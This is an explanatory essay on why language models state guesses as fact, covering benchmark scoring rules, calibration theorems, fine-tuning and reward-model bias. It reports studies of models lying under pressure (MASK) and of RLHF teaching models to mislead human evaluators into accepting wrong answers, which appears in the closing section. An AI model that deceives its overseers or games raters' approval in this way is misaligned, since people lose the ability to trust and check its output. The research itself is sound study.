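A calibration figure can also be left out when another organization runs the test. In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses the official prompt, and so collects the models' confidence scores, but counts only accuracy towards its overall ranking. An answer at 5% confidence therefore earns as much as the same answer at 95%, and abstaining earns nothing.

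### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis also runs a test with the kind of penalty that Wei and colleagues suggested. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models are told in the prompt to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

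With c correct answers, i incorrect ones, p partially correct ones and a abstentions (here a doesn't stand for attempts), the score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This is a net score like Anthropic's, expressed per 100 questions, and a partially correct answer also earns nothing. Leaving partial answers aside, its threshold for guessing is 50% for every model, whereas the F-score's is lower for weaker models. The prompt states that errors are worse than abstentions, but not how much worse.

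The grader is also more lenient than SimpleQA's toward some hedged answers. In one of its worked examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the answer key lists Carl Ginet. If a model answers that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader marks the response "not attempted" and applies no penalty. Under SimpleQA's instructions, the response would probably be marked incorrect because it names a wrong alternative.

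In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the first version. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although it was less accurate (36%) than GPT-5 and Grok 4 (both 39%). Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the Anthropic models' lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of the OpenAI and xAI models mainly to higher accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but scored above GPT-5 because it declined many of the questions it couldn't answer.

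A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence threshold for guessing from one half to one third. They also report that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### What a "hallucination rate" is a rate of

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, or i / (p + i + a). Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate isn't the share of a model's answers that are false.

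Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% on the first version, and secondhand reports give it a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. If that figure is right, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all the questions.

Hallucination rates and total errors can rank models differently. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. On these figures, GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but made fewer false claims. It answered more questions correctly and was slightly less likely to decline to answer the rest. Someone choosing a model for factual questions would probably care more about total errors. The hallucination rate is more useful for finding out whether models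 bluff, because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

The rate is imperfect even for that purpose, because it excludes lucky guesses, which count as right answers. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40 questions, declines to answer 20 and guesses on the other 20. If all the guesses are wrong, its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If five happen to be right, its rate is 15 out of 35, or 43%, although it guessed just as often.

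The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a rate of 20 out of 40. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 20 out of 39, even though it has given no more wrong answers than before.

### The latest results

Artificial Analysis launched the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions from the first version that models had largely mastered, as well as the 600 it had previously published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguities and errors. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

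Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, each at a high effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so given its net score, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrong. As with the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the most accurate model doesn't have the best net score.

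Caution alone isn't enough for a top net score either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three by net score, which implies that its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

The best score a year earlier was 4.8, on questions that were easier for most models. Since then, the leading models have become much better at knowing the answers, declining to answer when they don't know, or both. This is consistent with Ravikumar's concession that developers can make models better at abstaining even if the leaderboards aren't reformed.

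AA-Omniscience also contributes 15% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite ranking that many people use to compare models. The company gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. This weighting seems to encourage guessing.

The two parts of the index have different denominators, so how sure a model must be before answering helps its score depends on its existing results. For the model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, replacing an abstention with a right answer adds 0.10 points to the index through accuracy but subtracts about 0.06 through the hallucination rate. Replacing it with a wrong answer subtracts 0.125. This model would need to be about 78% sure before answering could be expected to raise its index score, a stricter standard than the net score's 50%. For a model that had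 not yet answered anything, the threshold would be only about a third. The weights thus encourage weak models to guess and discourage strong ones from doing so, though nothing suggests that anyone intended this.

### MASK and the model's own belief

Unlike all of these, the MASK benchmark scores honesty without checking claims against the facts. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 scenarios, each about something with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each, a prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a press statement that would sound better with a different figure. The researchers then ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program checks whether the claim made under pressure contradicts the one made without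 it.

The honesty score is the share of scenarios in which the model didn't lie. Among ten prominent models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of scenarios, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63%. The results support the criticism that truthfulness tests measure something other than honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These figures depend on an automated judge, which agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

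An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score, much as "No comment" gets a perfect truthfulness score on TruthfulQA. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of scenarios, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of them. The score counts all of these cases in its favour.

An unjustified claim can also pass. If a model gave 3 July every time it was asked for Kalai's birthday, that date would count as its belief, and asserting it under pressure would count as honest, even though repeating the date gives the model no better grounds for it.

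### Right answers without grounds

The tests of factual knowledge all compare an answer with a key, while MASK's honesty score compares it with the model's other answers. None of these scores depends on how the model reached its answer. Models are told not to explain their answers on AA-Omniscience. They are asked for an explanation on Humanity's Last Exam, but Artificial Analysis' grader checks only whether the final answer matches the key. So a lucky guess gets credit, and a well-justified answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faults such as ambiguity or conflicting sources. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam could be incorrect.

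Asking for sources doesn't solve the problem unless someone checks them. AA-Briefcase, another part of the Intelligence Index, tests models on office projects that come with thousands of files. According to the instructions that Artificial Analysis publishes for the rubric grader, the grader receives only the submitted work, not the files it cites. The grader checks whether a citation is "present, specific, and well-formed", so an invented citation in the right format could pass.

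Some tests do check whether claims are supported. HalluHard requires models to cite sources for what they say, and Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark compares each document with its source files and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. Support is harder to check when a model answers short questions from memory, because there is no document to compare the answer with.

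An error penalty can only partly make up for this, by lowering the average score for guessing. On the question about fake barns, suppose a model has narrowed the answer to Goldman or Ginet and picks one at random. On average, guessing does as well as abstaining under AA-Omniscience's net score, and better than abstaining under SimpleQA's F-score for any model with less than a perfect score. If the model happens to pick Ginet, it gets the same mark on both tests as a model that knew the answer.

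## Does next-word training already produce confident falsehoods?

A model may learn to state guesses as fact during pretraining, before anyone grades its answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does happen, and that it would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true. Next-word training scores a guess very differently from the way an exam does, but their argument is easy to confuse with the one about exam scores because both involve guessing.

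### How next-word training scores a guess

During pretraining, the model doesn't pick a single next word. It gives a probability to every word that could come next, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did. Researchers call this penalty log loss, or cross-entropy. For whole texts x from a training distribution p, a model p̂ has an average loss of

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)].

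If the model gives the right word a probability of 100%, the penalty is zero. The penalty is 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Since the probabilities add up to 100%, any probability the model gives to wrong words leaves less for the right one.

Suppose a sentence gives the birthday of someone a model has never come across, and all 365 dates are equally likely. Here is how four models would do on average.

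| Probabilities the model gives | Average log loss | Average exam mark for answering "3 July" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/365 on every date | 5.90 | 1/365 |
| 50% on 3 July, the rest spread evenly | 6.57 | 1/365 |
| 99% on 3 July, the rest spread evenly | 10.47 | 1/365 |
| 100% on 3 July | Infinite | 1/365 |

A right-or-wrong exam gives all four the same mark. Log loss is lowest for the model that spreads its probability evenly. In general, log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, which makes it a proper scoring rule.

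This contradicts a popular summary of why models hallucinate. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares a model to a student who doesn't know who negotiated a land purchase and writes "John Smith", because a tiny chance of a mark is better than none. He writes that students rarely do this because it would be embarrassing, but AIs have no shame. He says guessing is always the best strategy in training because "guessing correctly is rewarded, guessing incorrectly isn't punished".

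That describes binary grading well, but not pretraining. By Alexander's own account, a wrong prediction changes the model's weights towards the pattern that would have been right, which lowers the probability of the wrong answer. If an invented essay turns out to be correct one time in a million, log loss trains the model to give it a probability of one in a million and penalizes a higher one. Alexander is right that pretraining offers no way to leave a blank, because the model has to distribute its probability among possible next words even when nothing in the text so far indicates what comes next.

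### Why the loss favours calibration

Kalai and colleagues use a short calculation to show why log loss pushes a model towards calibration. Take the set T of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose that 30% of what the model generates falls in T, but only 20% of the training text does. Now multiply the model's probability for everything in T by a factor s, and rescale so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the loss changes at a rate of

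p̂(T) − p(T) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

A slightly smaller s would therefore lower the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. The size of this gap, δ, should shrink towards zero in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

A small δ is a weak condition because it compares only two totals at a single threshold. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the idea to the meaning of answers. Suppose 70% of a model's possible answers to certain questions mean the same thing, but that meaning is right less than 70% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of that answer. To do so, it would need an internal estimate of its confidence before it began to answer, and the paper predicts poor calibration where the model has no such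 estimate. The mechanism is a conjecture, but it suggests that pretraining can give a model information about its own uncertainty.

### Many possible dates, one flat sentence

Pretrained models can produce confident falsehoods even though log loss punishes overconfidence. The model's uncertainty lies in how it spreads probability over many possible sentences, and a reader sees only one of them. For example, a calibrated model might give a probability of 1/365 to each sentence of the form "She was born on 3 July". When it generates text, it draws one of these sentences, which has no hedge because the sentences it learned from had none.

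The people who wrote those sentences usually had no reason to hedge, because they knew the date. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021) describes this as a general problem with training by imitation, because the demonstrator may know more than the model that copies them. A model that imitates obituaries learns the confident style of someone who knew the deceased without learning the facts that person knew.

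Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate how next-word prediction can produce falsehoods with a sentence saying that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. If a model used the same probabilities to write such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them would be false. The model would be unlikely to break off with an admission of ignorance, because people seldom write one mid-sentence.

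Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose 2% of texts that mention someone's birthday say that the date is unknown. For an unfamiliar person, the best predictor gives 2% to "unknown" and spreads the other 98% over the 365 dates. It outputs "unknown" only as often as the writers did, even though it lacks the date every time. To help, the admissions would have to appear on the questions the model can't answer, and the writers couldn't have known which those would be.

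"Calibrated" can mean that a model expresses the right confidence in its answers, or that its probabilities match what people write. A model that answers a question about someone's birthday with "3 July, but there's only a 1 in 365 chance of that" expresses exactly the right confidence. It is also a poor predictor of text, because hardly anyone writes about birthdays that way. Pretraining favours matching what people write, but a user needs answers that express the right confidence.

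### Telling valid text from errors

Kalai and colleagues work out how many errors to expect by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. For hallucination, an error is any text that contains at least one plausible falsehood. Half the examples in the judging task come from the training text, which they assume in their proof is free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random.

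Any language model can act as the judge. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The theorem is that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that a text the model generates is an error |
| err_iiv | The share of "Is it valid?" judgements that the model gets wrong |
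| \|V\|/\|E\| | The number of valid texts divided by the number of errors |
| δ | The calibration gap, for texts with a probability above 1/\|E\| |

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model generates any error it labels valid with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error labeled valid therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv, which explains the factor of 2.

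The model can also reject valid texts by giving them a probability at or below the threshold, 1/|E|. Suppose these texts make up 30% of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, texts at or below the threshold must also make up 30% of its output. Valid texts can be only a small part of this 30%, at most |V|/|E| of all output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

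The unknown birthday shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold, so it classifies every date as an error. This is right for the false dates and wrong for the true one, which gives an error rate of 0.5 on the judging task. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

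A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. It puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so its δ is large and the bound falls to zero or below. The theorem rules out a model that both predicts text well and avoids errors on facts it cannot learn.

The same bound covers errors with other causes. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from the two words before it, so they had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", such a model must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. V3 breaks text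 into fragments longer than a letter, which makes letters hard to count, so its error didn't come from a missing fact.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific prediction. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next one. The training text either gives the correct answer or abstains. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

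err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

Facts that appear only once in the training data, called singletons, help estimate how many facts the model has never seen, though the model may well have memorised the singletons themselves. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next item will be new. When someone asks for a date the model has never seen, it has no grounds for any particular answer, but a model that imitates its training text will usually give a date anyway.

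The correction terms matter only for small samples. With a million examples, they reduce the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%, but with a billion, only to about 19%. In a supplement to the paper, Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so for facts like these, calibration doesn't force a model to make many more errors than the theorem's lower bound.

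The theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording, that users ask about the same things the training text covers, and that the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these assumptions fail. But real facts are rarely as arbitrary as those in the theorem. A model can often infer something about a fact it hasn't seen, such as a person's likely nationality from their name, which would make it right more often than the theorem allows.

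The bound is also uninformative about facts that the training text repeats. For national capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero and, as expected, models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because they recur on authors' and publishers' pages, in indexes and in other people's references. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have the capacity to store every title, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem. In Naboulsi's experiment, fabricated references were rare before post-training and common after it, so next-word training may not be their main cause.

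### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists giving an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often each entry was repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

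A hallucination rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But it means the singleton rate alone is a poor estimate of how much a model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot with the model and the data, and they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect.

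They then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to less hallucination. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repetition at the end increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%.

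This supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but the models didn't learn to express doubt. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made the models overconfident about some true facts, so they produced those facts more often when writing freely. That wouldn't help a user who asked about an unfamiliar person. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the experiment used fine-tuning rather than pretraining on ordinary text. The study also wasn't entirely independent of the theory. The published version thanks Kalai and Vempala for discussions and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the two men's initials and affiliations.

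### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warned against reading their theorem as proof that language models will always hallucinate. The theorem applies to models that are calibrated in the text-predicting sense, and later training can give up some of that calibration in exchange for fewer errors. Some people still conclude from results like these that hallucination is inevitable. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributes this view to OpenAI, but OpenAI's own summary of the research rejects it on the grounds that models "can abstain when uncertain".

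*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the strongest claim, that any model people use as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate. It defines hallucination as any inconsistency between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and no model can learn every computable function. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what these cover, such as 3 + 8 or the chemical symbol for gold, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

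The two sides define hallucination differently. Taken literally, Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the true function gives some other answer, much as binary grading counts it as a failure. Their theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods when it doesn't know the answer.

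The counterexample is also less reassuring than it sounds, because few people would want a chatbot that answered only a fixed list of questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes this point using the theory of computation. A system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, but it must make some if it has to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently rich class. It is therefore more useful to ask how many questions a system can answer while avoiding errors. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, are more optimistic about this, provided the training data are good and plentiful enough.

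Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. In the original setting of Kalai and Vempala, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't prevent hallucination either, as long as the model still innovates.

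This assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. For arbitrary facts, it means a model has to be miscalibrated in a particular way, by moving probability from dates it has never seen to statements it has grounds for, or to an admission that it doesn't know.

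### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example questions with answers written by people or by other models. This stage commonly uses log loss too, so the problem Gao described can return. If the person writing an answer knows something the model doesn't, the model learns to answer confidently without grounds.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question many times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

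The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped before it had learned most of the unknown facts, they did almost no harm. If training continued until the model had learned everything, its accuracy on new test questions fell, and the drop was larger when the mixture contained more unknown facts. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions about the facts that the original model had known best was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if it ran to the end.

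Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning unfamiliar facts about places could increase errors about who founded a company. But they measured hallucination by the drop in accuracy on a test where the model nearly always answered, and a model that had forgotten some facts would show the same drop. They also tested only one model.

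In another version, they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The figures below are for mixtures of half known and half unknown questions, with training stopped early. The shares of all questions are calculated from their reported results.

| Share of all test questions | Trained on the true answers | Trained on "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.0% | 36.3% |
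| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Abstained | 0% | 41.3% |

The relabelled model gave less than half as many wrong answers, so log loss can train a model to abstain if the examples match what it can answer correctly. But it gave fewer right answers too, so it would rank lower on accuracy.

Other studies, several of them reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), mostly support the link between unfamiliar facts and hallucination but explain it differently. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model given a question it can't answer imitates the responses it learned for unfamiliar training questions, which would explain why relabelling works. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This suggests that some errors come from new facts appearing in the wrong contexts rather than from a general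 tendency to answer confidently without knowing. According to the review, earlier experiments mostly mixed different types of knowledge and tested short questions answered from memory, so the effect may differ in other tasks.

Meta has already acted on the finding. According to Gekhman and colleagues, it chose fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models that agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining.

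## Do human raters and reward models prefer confident answers?

Fine-tuning on example answers usually uses the same log loss as pretraining, which penalizes misplaced confidence. Preference training, which commonly follows, scores an answer by how much people like it. If people prefer a confident answer to a hedged one with the same content, a chatbot can raise its score by sounding sure, whether or not its confidence is justified. There is good evidence that raters mark down expressed doubt, but less evidence that they like emphatic certainty.

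### How a slight preference becomes a habit

To predict which of two answers a rater will pick, a reward model gives them scores, r1 and r2, and converts the difference into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% predicted chance that raters choose either answer, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*). This is log loss again, applied to raters' choices instead of words. A reward model that fits its data well is therefore calibrated about what raters will choose, which isn't the same as what is true.

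Suppose raters compare "The bridge opened in 1932" with "I think the bridge opened in 1932", and choose the first 60% of the time. If g is the gap between the two scores, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g),

which is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6. That gives g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Raters chose the hedged version 40% of the time, but the next stage of training can make the language model hedge much less often than that, because it increases expected reward and the plain wording always scores 0.41 higher. Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy in theory multiplies the original odds of the plain wording by e^(0.41/β). A model that began by hedging half its answers would then use the plain wording 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. Real training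 may stop well short of this optimum, but it can still turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model.

A preference for correct answers doesn't cancel this out. Suppose a correct answer adds 2 points to the reward regardless of its wording. An unsure model still gains 0.41 by dropping "I think" from its guess, whether the guess is right or wrong. Hedging raises the reward only if raters penalize confident errors more than hedged ones, which requires them to notice the errors.

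### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) searched four public preference datasets for phrases expressing doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") or certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts expressing doubt won 9% less often than plain texts, which had neither kind of phrase, and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty. But phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), and texts containing them tended to lose to plain ones. The raters seem to have disliked expressed doubt without especially liking expressed certainty.

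Readers take a plain statement as certain, so a model that merely stops hedging will sound confident. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about national capitals, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

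The figures from the datasets don't isolate the effect of wording, because the texts also differed in content. Hedged answers may often have been worse, so a rater who picked the more confident of two answers may often have been picking the better one. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones.

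In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers then checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

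The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary versions, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more. Tone changed how true a text seemed to raters, even when they were looking specifically for falsehoods. The researchers admit that their own checks weren't a neutral standard, since they knew what they were testing.

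Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 in this experiment. That doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since good answers may come across as more assertive. A model can also get the same ratings with less assertive answers. At the same level of rated quality, responses from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2 13B.

In an earlier part of the same study, Hosking and colleagues used 900 texts to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. This suggests a strong incentive to answer, but most of the tasks were writing tasks, and a model that refuses to write a product description isn't admitting ignorance of a fact. Raters might be kinder to a model that says it doesn't know somebody's birthday.

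### What reward models score highly

In principle a reward model could smooth out raters' quirks. The two studies that tested reward models directly found a large bias instead.

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on responses to questions about capitals, written in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a predicted chance of more than 99% that raters would choose the plain version. The raters' bias was far smaller in the preference datasets used to train this reward model.

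The difference may come partly from the design of the test. Pairs of texts in the datasets differ in many ways at once, which dilutes the effect of a hedge, while the responses in this experiment differed in little besides the hedge. National capitals are also easy to look up, so a sensible rater might well mark down a needless "perhaps". A reward model should penalise hedging less when the question is hard, but this experiment didn't test for that.

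Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and added a confidence score to each answer. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. Both of the models they examined in detail consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other, even for the worse answers. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

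Raters probably didn't teach this bias directly, since preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence scores. A reward model starts out as a language model, and it may have learned from ordinary text that "Confidence: 2" tends to accompany poor work. If so, retraining raters alone wouldn't remove the bias.

Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of chatbots before and after preference training, using multiple-choice common-sense questions. The earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later versions gave mostly high ones. This is consistent with the bias, although the comparison alone can't show that the bias caused it.

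Their two corrections come nearer to a causal test. The first retrains the reward model so that a high confidence score raises the reward of an answer raters chose and lowers the reward of one they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. An answer one point better than average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states zero confidence. For an answer one point worse than average, the effects reverse.

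Both methods reduced calibration error on six sets of questions compared with ordinary preference training, while keeping accuracy about the same or improving it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first method lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. A control version that asked for confidence scores during training but kept the original reward model was less well calibrated than either method, so the biased reward caused at least part of the calibration error.

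The formula still doesn't reward accurate confidence. Because the adjustment is linear in s, a model does best by claiming full confidence whenever its answer's expected score is even slightly above average, and no confidence whenever it is slightly below, so stating 70% is never optimal. The score comes from the reward model, so the correction teaches a model to be confident in answers that people like. The correction is easier to apply because it needs no answer key, but it can't correct for raters who were fooled.

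### Convincing people of wrong answers

Preference training can also win approval by making the case for an answer more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with nobody trying to make the model deceptive. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), then argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the model's output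 before and after preference training.

They trained the reading model against two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about passages like these. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests.

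| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

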